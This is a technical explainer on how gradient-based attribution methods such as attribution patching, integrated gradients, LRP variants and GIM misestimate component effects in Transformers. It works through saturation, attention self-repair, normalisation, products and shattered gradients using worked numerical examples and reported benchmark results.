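Adding second derivatives corrects only part of the error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error of attribution patching into a dominant quadratic term, which takes one product with the matrix of second derivatives to compute, and a smaller cubic remainder. For the swap from 0.99 to 0.01, the quadratic term is $-0.41$, which moves the estimate from $-0.09$ to $-0.50$, but the remainder is larger, at $-0.48$. Starting from 0.999, the corrected estimate is only $-0.11$, because a quadratic curve fitted at the flat end of a softmax contains almost no information about the steep part further along.

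A saturated weight also does not guarantee a large error. If $g_j - m_j$ is near zero, moving the weight has almost no effect on the output, so an estimate of zero is accurate. This fits the argument in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that curvature at an activation cannot by itself predict the dominant error.

### Recomputing the softmax exactly

The softmax is cheap to compute, and Kramár and colleagues use this in their query-key fix. Ordinary attribution patching replaces everything after a query or key with a straight line. The fix computes the new attention weights exactly and applies the linear approximation only to what follows:

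$$\hat{I} = \sum_k (s'_k - s_k)\,g_k.$$

For the swap, this gives $-0.98\,g_1 + 0.98\,g_2 = -0.98$, which is exact because the example has no nonlinearity after the softmax. In a real model, later layers still introduce errors.

For queries, the procedure combines the second prompt's queries with the original prompt's keys, which takes about as much computation as the model's normal attention. Keys are harder, because each key affects the weights of every later position. Recomputing a full row of weights for every pair of key and query takes on the order of $T^3$ operations per head for a prompt of $T$ tokens, or a billion for 1,000 tokens. But a patched key changes only one score in each row, and the other positions' weights stay in the same proportion to one another. The formula for $\Delta z$ above then requires only the new value of $s_j$, which reduces the computation to the order of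 $T^2$ operations. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues tested the query-key fix in 2024 on the open model Pythia-12B. The original prompt ended with "City: Barcelona, Country:" and the second prompt replaced Barcelona with Beijing. They patched each head's queries, keys, values and outputs one at a time and compared the true ranking of effects with the ranking from attribution patching. Attribution patching ranked many components with large effects far too low, most noticeably among the keys and queries. In many of these cases, the patch changed attention a lot, as one would expect if saturation was the cause. With the fix, far fewer components were misranked. A further change, aimed at effects that cancel, helped less on this prompt pair.

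Kramár and colleagues compared ranks and did not examine how closely the estimated effect sizes matched the true ones. The comparison shows that the fix helps to find important queries and keys, which was their purpose. For MLP neurons, they recommend plain attribution patching when the effects are averaged over many prompt pairs. They measure a neuron after its activation function, so the patched value does not pass directly into a function that may be flat.

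The fix applies only to patches of the queries and keys themselves. The gradient for a token embedding, or for a head in an earlier layer, still passes back through the slope of every later softmax. Kramár and colleagues describe an extension to connections between components, which computes how an earlier component would change a later query or key and then recomputes the softmax. This takes more multiplications for each connection.

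Integrated gradients also gets around saturation, by averaging the slope over a path. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses it to explain a single attention weight. The path multiplies all the scores by a number $t$ that rises from 0 to 1 in 64 steps, so the head starts with equal attention to every position and ends with its actual weights. In the two-position example, the weight of 0.99 is 0.49 above an equal split, and integrated gradients distributes all of that 0.49. Gradient × input at the actual scores, taking the second score as zero, accounts for only 0.045. A source that raises every score equally correctly gets no credit. However, the method explains only why the head attended to a position, not whether this affected the model's answer.

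### Attention self-repair

Self-repair occurs when other parts of a model compensate for a change to one part, as the backup name mover heads do in GPT-2 small. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, describe a form of self-repair within a single attention head. In their example, three positions have weights $[0.5, 0.5, 0]$ and values $[1, 1, 0]$, so the head's output is 1. Removing the first score moves all the weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Removing both moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. This is the same OR-like pattern as in $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$.

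The gradients are zero too. With $z$ equal to the head's output, $g = [1, 1, 0]$, and for the first score

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_1} = 0.5\,\big[0.5\,(1-1) + 0\,(1-0)\big] = 0.$$

Neither weight is saturated here. The factor $s_1(1-s_1)$ is 0.25, its highest possible value, and the gradient vanishes only because $g_1 = m_1$.

Edin and colleagues turn the example into a general proposition. Let $\mathcal{I}_\epsilon$ be the set of positions whose weight exceeds a small threshold $\epsilon$. If all positions in this set have nearly the same $g$, the gradient with respect to each of their scores is near zero. For a position $j$ in the set, this gradient is $s_j\sum_k s_k(g_j - g_k)$. Every term in the sum is small, because $g_j - g_k$ is close to zero by assumption when $k$ is in the set, and $s_k$ is at most $\epsilon$ when it is not.

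Small terms can still add up, so the proof also requires the positions outside the set to have little total weight. This condition is easy to meet in a short prompt but can fail in a long one, where 500 positions with a weight of 0.001 each would have half of the attention.

The assumption is about what the values contribute to this output, so the value vectors don't have to be similar. Two positions may hold quite different information and still have the same effect on the choice between "Mary" and "John".

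Under self-repair, unlike under saturation, a small gradient accurately predicts the effect of removing a single score. The exact formula is $\Delta z = (s'_j - s_j)(g_j - m_j)$, and under self-repair $g_j - m_j$ is close to zero, so removing the score has almost no effect, however far its weight moves. The model may still need the head to attend to at least one of the positions, as when a prompt gives the same clue twice, but measuring one score at a time cannot detect this. When the weight is saturated, patching the single score has a large effect that the gradient does not predict.

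This also explains why the query-key fix does not help when a patch changes one key under self-repair. Its formula sums the changes in all the attention weights, so it includes the compensation by other positions, although Edin and colleagues describe the fix as ignoring the softmax's normalisation. The fix returns a value near zero because the patch's actual effect is near zero.

### How often self-repair occurs

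To find cases in real models, Edin and colleagues looked at attention vectors, each of which holds one head's weights at one position. They ranked all weights by $g_j s_j$ and kept the vectors with at least one weight in the top 1 per cent. They also required at least two positions above a threshold $\epsilon$ of 0.01. Over those positions, they computed the coefficient of variation of $g$ (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and counted a case as self-repair if the coefficient was below 0.1. For example, values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 would pass, with a coefficient of 0.08, but 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 would fail.

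Every input to the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models tested contained such cases, with averages between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts are hard to interpret without a total. Llama 3.2 1B has 512 attention heads, so a prompt of 336 tokens, the average length in the fact-checking dataset FEVER, has about 172,000 attention vectors. Even 1,200 cases would be less than 1 per cent of them, although Edin and colleagues searched only vectors with a highly ranked weight. The counts also depend on the thresholds, which they say they chose only to get a countable set for plotting. Raising the limit on the coefficient to 0.2 added cases with weaker self-repair. They also did not check how much weight the remaining positions held in total, so some cases in long prompts may not meet the proposition's conditions.

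They then removed the two largest scores in each vector, first separately and then together. If the scores acted independently, the joint effect would equal the sum of the separate effects. On FEVER with Llama 3.2 1B, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum. They report similar results for other models and datasets, and for groups of three scores.

They measured these effects as changes in $\sum_k g_k s_k$, with the $g$ values held fixed, instead of running the rest of the model. This isolates the softmax because later components can't compensate, but it also makes the result partly a consequence of how they selected the vectors. They chose vectors in which the main positions have similar $g$, so removing one of those positions must have little effect if together they hold most of the weight. The large effect of removing them jointly is more informative, because it arises only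 if the weight moves to positions with a different $g$. The test therefore establishes that redundant pairs exist within heads, but it doesn't measure how much they matter for the model's final output.

### Softening the softmax on the backward pass

Temperature-adjusted softmax gradients, part of Edin and colleagues' GIM method, are meant to restore credit to redundant scores. The forward pass is unchanged, but the backward pass uses the weights $\mathrm{softmax}(a/T)$ in the gradient formula, with a temperature $T$ above 1. The higher temperature spreads the weights more evenly, so positions that had almost no weight now contribute to the sum. If their $g$ differs from that of the redundant positions, the terms no longer cancel.

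Dividing the scores by $T$ gives the same weights as multiplying them by $t = 1/T$ on the integrated-gradients path described above, so with $T = 2$ the method in effect takes the slope at the midpoint of that path. It therefore also helps with saturation. In the swap from 0.99 to 0.01, the softened weights are 0.91 and 0.09. Using them in the formula instead of the original weights changes the estimate from $-0.091$ to $-0.76$, much closer to the true $-0.98$.

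A slightly changed version of the self-repair example shows what the method does to redundant scores. Let the weights be 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001, again with $g = [1, 1, 0]$, and lower the scores by 10:

| Change | Exact change in $z$ | Ordinary gradient | Softened gradient, $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score only | −0.001 | −0.005 | −0.11 |
| First and second score | −0.956 | −0.010 | −0.21 |

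For the joint change, the softened gradient is about twenty times larger than the ordinary one, but its estimate is still less than a quarter of the true effect. For the single change, its estimate is about a hundred times too large. Edin and colleagues found in their plots for Llama 3.2 1B on FEVER that softened gradients matched joint effects better than ordinary gradients did. The closeness of the match will depend on the temperature and on how much weight the other positions started with.

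GIM's temperature of $T = 2$ was chosen from results for Gemma-2 2B on FEVER and on HateXplain, a dataset for detecting hate speech. In a later sweep from 1 to 100, the best temperature varied by model and dataset, and very high values made the explanations worse. At $T = 1$ the softmax gradient is the ordinary one, so comparing 1 with 2 isolates the effect of softening, with GIM's changes at normalisation layers and products left in place. Raising $T$ from 1 to 2 increased comprehensiveness on HateXplain from 0.50 to 0.63 for Qwen 2.5 3B. On FEVER, it rose only from 0.39 to 0.42 for Gemma-2 2B and fell from 0.62 to 0.51 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, so softening is evidently not a general improvement.

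Edin and colleagues themselves think a gradient should estimate the joint effect only if the perturbation would change several interacting scores. Patching one key changes one score in each later position's attention vector, so the top row of the table applies and the ordinary gradient is closer to the true effect. Patching a query can change every score in the vector, so the bottom row may apply. In that case the ordinary gradient fails because of saturation, since the two redundant positions together hold 0.999 of the weight and act like a single saturated position. For a query, the query-key fix handles this correctly without a temperature and gives the exact $-0.956$ in the example.

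A component many layers earlier is the hard case because it might affect one of the redundant scores or all of them, and the number of paths through which it could affect them grows exponentially with depth. Edin and colleagues assumed that every perturbation affects all the interacting scores. They call this assumption naive and leave estimating when it holds to future work.

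## Normalisation, gating and modified backward rules

Two other operations in a Transformer distort gradient × input. The division in a normalisation layer makes the scores sum to almost zero, whatever the output is. A product of two quantities that both depend on the input, as in a gated MLP, makes them sum to about twice the output. The usual repair is a modified backward rule, which changes backpropagation but not the model's output. In most tests the modified scores match the effects of removing tokens better than plain gradients do. But they are no longer computed from the model's actual derivatives, and rules that hold attention constant ignore the input's effect on where each head attends.

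### Normalisation

Take RMSNorm on a vector of two numbers, and let the output be the sum of the two normalised numbers:

$$f = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2}{2}}.$$

At $(3, 4)$, $r$ is 3.54 and the output is 1.98. Doubling both inputs also doubles $r$, so the output stays at 1.98. More generally, $f(tx) = f(x)$ for every positive $t$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ at $t = 1$ gives

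$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = 0.$$

The left-hand side is the sum of the gradient × input scores, so the scores have to cancel:

| Input removed | Gradient × input | Same, with $r$ held constant | Actual fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 3$ | 0.136 | 0.849 | 0.566 |
| $x_2 = 4$ | −0.136 | 1.131 | 0.566 |
| Both | 0 | 1.980 | 1.980 |

The gradient is correct for small changes. The output is highest when the two inputs are equal, so raising the larger input, $x_2$, slightly lowers the output. But removing $x_2$ also lowers the output, by 0.566, so its negative score has the wrong sign for the effect of removal.

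Holding $r$ at 3.54 when computing the gradient gives each input a score equal to its value divided by $r$, and the scores sum to the output. These scores overstate the effect of removing one input, because removing $x_1$ also lowers $r$ to 2.83, which raises the normalised $x_2$ from 1.13 to 1.41. This compensation is a form of self-repair, and Edin and colleagues hold the normalisation factor constant to exclude it. In this example, the constant-$r$ scores are still closer than the plain scores to the effects of removing single inputs.

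The error has a simple form when the output is linear after the normalisation, $f = w \cdot x / r$. The gradient × input score of any part $c$ of the vector $x$, such as what one attention head added to the residual stream, is then

$$\frac{w \cdot c}{r} - f\,\frac{x \cdot c}{\lVert x \rVert^2}.$$

The first term is what $c$ contributes at the actual value of $r$. The second subtracts a share of the whole output, proportional to how much $c$ adds to the squared length of $x$. In the example, the shares are 9/25 and 16/25. A head that writes a long vector with no bearing on the answer therefore gets a negative score whenever the output is positive, while the subtraction barely changes the score of a short vector at right angles to the rest of the stream.

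In GPT-2, a final normalisation layer precedes the logits. The scores of all parts of the stream at the last position therefore sum to almost zero, however far the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John". This should affect attribution patching less, because it multiplies the gradient by the difference between two activations. If the patch leaves the length of the stream nearly unchanged, the subtracted term is small.

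Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the general result for LayerNorm. Write $R$ for a gradient × input score and $\epsilon$ for the small constant that LayerNorm adds to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Then

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}\right)\sum_i R(y_i),$$

where $x$ is the vector before the layer and $y$ the vector after it. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the total survives the backward pass. They describe this as a break of conservation, the requirement that the total score stay the same from layer to layer.

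The break also appeared in trained models. Ali and colleagues compared the model's output with the sum of the explanation scores for a film-review classifier and a digit classifier. For the digits, the sums from gradient × input were almost anticorrelated with the outputs. When they held the normalisation factor and attention weights constant, the sums followed the outputs closely, and the remaining gaps probably came from bias terms.

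### Products

Edin and colleagues illustrate the problem with products by a single query-key match. Let $X = 3$ be the input, $W_Q = 4$ and $W_K = 5$. The query is 12, the key is 15 and the score is $12 \times 15 = 180$. Setting $X$ to zero lowers the score by 180. By the product rule, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial (QK)}{\partial X} = W_Q K + Q W_K = 60 + 60 = 120,$$

so gradient × input gives $3 \times 120 = 360$. Each half of the gradient measures the effect of $X$ through one factor while the other stays fixed, and each alone accounts for the full 180.

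Their correction halves the gradient wherever two such factors meet, which gives the exact answer here. It is exact only because the replacement value is zero:

| $X = 3$ replaced by | Actual fall in score | Gradient estimate | Halved estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 360 | 180 |
| 1 | 160 | 240 | 120 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 | 60 |
| 2.9 | 11.8 | 12 | 6 |

When the replacement value is above 1.5, half the original value, the ordinary gradient gives a closer estimate. Activation patching often uses a second prompt that differs by one word, which changes some activations only a little, so halving the gradient can make good estimates worse.

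Halving can also fail when the replacement is zero. In the earlier example $f = x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, it predicts 0.5 for each input taken separately, where the plain score of 1 was correct. The same happens if an attention head contributes to a query but not to the matching key. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by two is too coarse when a component contributes more to one factor than to the other.

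The surplus factor can change the ranking of scores because it differs between paths. The residual stream lets information bypass any layer, so some paths from a token to the output run through many products and others through few. A path through three doubled products is weighted eight times too heavily relative to a path that avoids them. This uneven weighting may explain why such a crude correction helps in practice.

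In a gated MLP, the activation function adds another error. Many such MLPs use SiLU, $g(u) = u\,\sigma(u)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose the gate's input $u$ is 2 and the other projection is 1, both proportional to the token's vector. The neuron's output is $g(2) \times 1 = 1.76$. The score through the other projection is also 1.76, but the score through the gate is $u\,g'(u) = 2.18$, because the slope of SiLU includes the change in $\sigma(u)$. The total is 3.94, or 2.2 times the output. Halving the total gives 1.97, and also treating $\sigma(u)$ as a constant gives 1.76, which equals the output.

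No fixed factor corrects the total of the gradient × input scores when attention weights multiply values. Suppose a head attends to two positions with attention scores of 2 and 0, so that the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the values are 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.88, and the gradient × input scores through the values sum to the same number. The path through the softmax contributes $2 \times 0.88 \times 0.12 = 0.21$ twice, because each attention score is a product of query and key. This adds 0.42 and brings the total to 1.30. If the two values are swapped, the output is 0.12 but the total is −0.30.

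For centred inputs, Ali and colleagues give the general form of the surplus as twice the covariance between attention scores and values under the attention weights, multiplied by the gradient of the head's output. The surplus is positive when the head attends most to positions whose values raise the explained output, and negative when it attends most to those that lower it.

### Four changes to the backward pass

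Most of the repairs come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It was designed for the pixels of image classifiers, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to score the heads of a Transformer. LRP starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing what each neuron receives among the neuron's inputs. For a linear layer with $z_j = \sum_i x_i W_{ij}$, the basic rule is

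$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j,$$

where the small $\varepsilon$, which takes the sign of $z_j$, prevents division by zero. If $R_j$ is the gradient × input score $z_j\,\partial f/\partial z_j$, then $z_j$ cancels and $R_i$ is $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. On linear layers, this rule and gradient × input are therefore the same method. They differ at the nonlinear operations, where each modified rule changes one line. Square brackets below mark a quantity that the backward pass treats as a constant.

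The constant normalisation factor changes LayerNorm to

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\big[\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}\big]}.$$

The layer then behaves as a fixed linear map, and the scores no longer cancel.

Constant attention weights change the head's output to

$$o = \sum_k [s_k]\,v_k.$$

Scores pass back through this head only via its values, not its queries or keys, so neither saturation nor attention self-repair can affect the result.

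Ali and colleagues use these two rules, a combination that later work calls CP-LRP. They implement each rule in PyTorch with a call to `detach()`, which stops the gradient at that point, and then run ordinary gradient × input. This takes no more time than the unmodified method.

A constant gate changes the activation function to

$$g(u) = u\,[\sigma(u)].$$

The derivative of SiLU is zero near $u = -1.28$, where the function reaches its minimum of −0.28, so gradient × input gives a neuron at that point a score of zero. Holding the gate constant gives a score of −0.28. LRP gives the same result because it assigns an activation function's whole score to its single input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early Transformer versions of LRP, including that of Ali and colleagues, did not apply this rule in the MLPs.

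The halved product changes the derivative of a product $pq$ to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(q\,\partial p + p\,\partial q\big).$$

Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, show that splitting a product equally between its factors $p$ and $q$ is one choice among many. If the scores for $p$ and $q$ each sum correctly, counting bias terms as inputs, then any weights $a$ and $b$ with $a + b = 1$ make the scores for the product sum correctly too. Setting one weight to zero gives the constant-factor rule. Conservation therefore doesn't determine whether to split the product equally or hold one factor constant, just as completeness doesn't determine how integrated gradients should divide the output.

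AttnLRP, by Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, sends scores through the attention weights as well as the values. It halves at each product, and for the softmax it uses

$$R(a_i) = a_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Big).$$

Substituting $R(s_i) = s_i\,\partial f/\partial s_i$ shows that this is the ordinary gradient × input score, so AttnLRP keeps the softmax's vanishing gradients. It also does not strictly conserve relevance at the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues argue that part of the softmax's output should be attributed to a hidden bias and not to the inputs, because a softmax over $N$ positions outputs $1/N$ for each even when all its inputs are zero. Of the head's 0.88 in the two-position example, AttnLRP passes 0.44 back through the values and 0.10 through the scores, and the remaining 0.34 goes to the bias.

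The table lists how each method treats each operation, with GIM, the method of Edin and colleagues, in the last column:

| Operation | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | LibraGrad | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division in normalisation | Constant factor | Total preserved | Constant factor | Constant factor |
| Attention weight × value | Constant weight | Halved | Constant weight | Halved |
| Softmax | No score enters | Ordinary gradient | No score enters | Softened |
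| Query × key | No score enters | Halved | No score enters | Halved |
| Activation function | Ordinary gradient | Constant gate | Constant gate | Ordinary gradient |
| Product in a gated MLP | Ordinary gradient | Halved | Halved | Halved |

### Measured gains

Ali and colleagues tested their two rules separately. They started from a text of unknown-word tokens, restored the real tokens from the highest-scoring down, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better. The models were Transformer classifiers:

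| Dataset | Gradient × input | Constant attention | Constant normalisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Tweets, hate speech | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the normalisation rule. Holding attention constant made the result slightly worse on IMDB when used alone, but added a small gain when combined with the normalisation rule.

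Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP is more faithful than earlier methods on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision Transformers. An independent comparison by Edin and colleagues supports this for smaller language models. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, AttnLRP achieved a comprehensiveness of 0.66 for Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 0.18 for gradient × input. Across five Llama and Qwen models and six datasets, AttnLRP had higher comprehensiveness than gradient × input in 29 of the 30 combinations.

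The evidence for LibraGrad comes from vision. Mehri and colleagues removed the highest-scoring parts of images and measured how much this harmed classification by ViT-B, a vision Transformer. Higher results are better, and removing parts in random order scores 26.9. Averaged over four datasets, LibraGrad's modified backward rules raised the result for gradient × input only from 37.0 to 38.1. On one of the four, a set of X-ray images, they lowered it from 25.5 to 21.6. They helped FullGrad+ much more, raising its average from 48.1 to 62.8. FullGrad+ adds up the scores at every layer and those of the bias terms, so on this network the modified rules seem to have helped mainly when combined with scores from inside the model. CP-LRP scored 33.9 on the same test, less than unmodified gradient × input, so its gains on text classifiers did not carry over to this test.

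Edin and colleagues also ran an ablation study that removed GIM's three changes one at a time. They replaced tokens with the embedding of a space, starting from the highest-ranked, and averaged the relative fall in output. The comprehensiveness on BoolQ was:

| Model | Full GIM | Without constant normalisation | Without halved products | Without softened softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
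| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

Halving the products helped every model, and the softened softmax made little difference on this dataset. The normalisation rule helped four models but hurt the fifth, Qwen 2.5 3B. Dropping the rule raised that model's comprehensiveness on five of the six datasets, for example from 0.63 to 0.81 on HateXplain, but worsened its sufficiency on BoolQ from 0.23 to 0.39. Nobody has explained why this model differs, so a rule that works on one model needs to be tested on others.

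According to Edin and colleagues, the normalisation and product rules together gain much more than either does alone. Because the rules depend on one another, each figure in the table measures what one rule adds to the other two, and the figures would not sum to the gain of the whole method.

### Frozen attention in attribution graphs

Circuit tracing uses the constant rules for a different purpose, which is to build attribution graphs. An attribution graph describes how a model produced one output token on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the output logits, and the active features, which are interpretable units inside the model. To obtain these features, researchers replace each MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLP's output from a small number of active features. Extra nodes represent the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoders fail to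 reproduce.

The method then freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on the prompt. With these fixed, every feature affects the later ones linearly, and a feature's activity is the sum of its incoming effects, up to its activation threshold. Gradient × input therefore measures each direct effect exactly, so the graph's edges contain no Taylor error.

Such a graph can show that "Mary" reached the output because a name mover head copied it from an earlier position, but not why that head attended to "Mary" rather than "John". Because attention is frozen, the graph has no edge for the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers' queries, although this influence largely determines which name the model produces.

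Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this gap by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding the result to the graphs. Interactions suit this task because an attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. If each is a sum of feature contributions, the score splits exactly into one term for each pair of query and key features, and each term depends on both features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* also treats explaining why each head attends where it does as a crucial part of finding a circuit.

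### Whether a modified rule still describes the model

The main objection to all these rules is that they no longer compute the model's derivative. Unlike an ordinary gradient, a modified score need not measure local sensitivity correctly, so it has to be judged by how well it performs in tests.

Halving the relevance at each product also makes the scores depend on how a programmer wrote the model. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, where the output is 24. If the model computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the bracket, then splits the bracket's share, so the inputs score 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they score 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same, and removing any one input lowers the output by 24 in both cases.

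They also trained a small image classifier with attention but no softmax, whose matrix products can be evaluated in either order without changing the output. The AttnLRP scores for the two orders correlated at only 0.79. This shows that the rule is arbitrary, but not how much that matters in a language model, because the softmax between these products in a standard Transformer prevents regrouping them this way. Splitting a product of three factors equally in one step would remove the dependence on order in the example, giving 8 to each factor. You and colleagues suggest something similar, treating larger blocks of attention as a single operation.

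Treating attention weights as constant gives a token no credit for its influence on attention. Edin and colleagues reject the rule for this reason and soften the softmax instead.

Defenders can answer that the scores better predict the effects of interventions, which is usually what people want from them. Some of the best evidence for this comes from You and colleagues, who are critics of LRP. They masked one token at a time in BERT, an older Transformer, measured the change in the logit and correlated the changes with each method's scores. On SST film reviews, CP-LRP reached a correlation of 0.52, against 0.22 for AttnLRP, which sends scores through the softmax. Most of the improvement came from freezing attention in the middle and later layers. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

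*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) found a similar benefit from holding attention constant in a vision Transformer. When the full gradient was let through attention, its measure of how well the scores locate the relevant object fell from 0.711 to 0.624. This is weaker support, because scores can locate the right object without matching what the model used. The paper describes scores under constant attention as explanations of the network given the attention pattern it produced.

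The constant rules compute the exact derivative of a different function, in which the attention weights, the normalisation factors or the gates stay at their recorded values. One can run that function, remove a token and measure the change. In the two-number example, removing $x_1$ while holding $r$ at 3.54 lowers the output by exactly the 0.849 that the rule predicts. The halved product does not correspond to such a frozen function, but for two separate inputs it equals the average of the effects of removing an input before and after the other. In $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, those effects are 1 and 0.

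The dispute is therefore about whether the altered calculation predicts what happens in the intact model, and existing tests cover only part of that question. Comprehensiveness removes many tokens at once, which favours rules that halve products and hold the normalisation factor constant. Masking one token of a film review tests individual effects, but the words that determine the review's sentiment may act mostly through the values that attention heads copy, in which case treating attention as constant loses little.

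A more decisive experiment would patch components that act mainly through queries and keys, such as the S-inhibition heads, and let the whole model recompute. Treating attention as constant should give these heads scores near zero for their effect on the name movers. If real patches show large effects there and AttnLRP or GIM predicts them, the objection holds for finding circuits. If those methods do no better than constant attention, propagating through the softmax adds error without recovering the missing information. The same comparison on components that act through values would show how much freezing attention helps. Both comparisons would need models that were not used to tune the rules, and replacement activations from real prompts as well as zeros, since halving is exact only for zeros. A rule that passed could still fail a separate check of whether its scores change when the model's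 weights are randomised.

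## Shattered gradients and noise

Saturation makes gradients too small. If a function has many small, steep ripples, its gradients can instead be far too large or have the wrong sign, and they can differ completely between two inputs for which the model gives almost the same output. People call such gradients noisy. They use the same word when scores change because someone retrained the model with another random seed, or because someone chose other prompts. These problems have different causes, and averaging does something different for each:

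| Problem | What varies | What an average describes |
|---|---|---|
| Roughness of the function | The input, by a tiny amount | A blurred version of the model |
| Variation between training runs | The random seed | What models trained in this way have in common |
| Sampling error | The set of prompts | The same model's typical behaviour, more precisely |

### A gradient that is correct but useless

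Take $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. The output never strays more than 0.01 from a straight line with a slope of 1. But the derivative is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between −9 and 11 and completes a full swing every time $x$ changes by 0.006:

| $x$ | Output | Gradient | Gradient × input | Fall in output with $x$ at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 1.008 | 6.62 | 6.62 | 1.008 |
| 1.001 | 1.010 | −2.92 | −2.92 | 1.010 |
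| 1.002 | 1.004 | −8.86 | −8.88 | 1.004 |

Each gradient correctly measures local sensitivity, for changes in $x$ of about 0.0001. But as an estimate of the effect of setting $x$ to zero, gradient × input is more than six times too large in the first row and has the wrong sign in the other two. The ripple barely affects perturbation when the change in $x$ is large, because it can add at most 0.02 to any measured difference in output.

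Integrated gradients also works in principle, because by completeness the score of a single input must equal the change in output, but the points on the path must be close enough together to resolve the ripple. For $x = 1$ and a zero reference, 500 midpoint steps give a score of 1.010, which is nearly exact, but 50 steps give 0.85 and 20 steps give −0.56.

### Gradients along a line of inputs

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) asked whether deep networks behave like this. They built networks with random, untrained weights and 200 neurons in each hidden layer that turn one number into another. The neurons used the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, and its autocorrelation, which is the correlation between derivatives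 a given number of points apart.

In a network with one hidden layer, the derivative is a sum of the weights of the active neurons. As $x$ grows, neurons switch on one after another, and each adds a random weight to the sum. Neighbouring inputs share most of their active neurons, so the derivative drifts like a random walk. In a network with 24 layers, the derivative looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before. Balduzzi and colleagues called such gradients shattered.

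The effect of depth follows from counting paths. The gradient of a ReLU network at some neuron is a sum over all paths from that neuron to the output, and a path contributes the product of its weights if every neuron on it is active. Because the weights are independent with mean zero, different paths are uncorrelated. The correlation between the gradients at two inputs therefore depends only on the paths that are active for both. Suppose each of $L$ layers has $N$ neurons and weights of variance $2/N$, and that half the neurons in a layer are active for each input and a quarter for both. Then

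$$\text{variance} = \left(N\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac2N\right)^L = 1, \qquad \text{covariance} = \left(N\cdot\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac2N\right)^L = \frac{1}{2^L}.$$

A residual network adds each layer's output to its input, so a path can also bypass the layer. Each layer then multiplies the variance by $1 + 1$ and the covariance by $1 + \tfrac12$, so the correlation falls to $(3/4)^L$, which is still exponential decay.

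Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values across a batch of examples, slows the decay much more. The running total grows with every layer, and normalisation divides what the next layer reads by the size of that total. Layer $l$ therefore adds roughly $1/l$ to the variance factor instead of 1. The product of the factors $1 + 1/l$ is $L + 1$, while the product of the factors $1 + 1/(2l)$ for the covariance grows like $\sqrt L$. Their ratio shrinks only as $1/\sqrt L$:

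| Layers | Plain network, $1/2^L$ | Residual, $(3/4)^L$ | Residual with batch normalisation, about $1/\sqrt L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 24 | 0.00000006 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| 100 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 0.10 |

Scaling down what each layer adds helps further. Balduzzi and colleagues predict that a scaling factor of 0.1 raises the correlation at 100 layers from 0.1 to 0.7.

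In networks with batch normalisation, a quarter of the neurons were active for both inputs on average, as assumed. Without batch normalisation, the shared fraction rose with depth, so the formula for plain networks probably overstates the decay in that case. Convolutional networks on small photographs followed the predicted pattern. The gradients for different images lost their visible structure in a 50-layer plain network but kept it in a residual network of the same depth.

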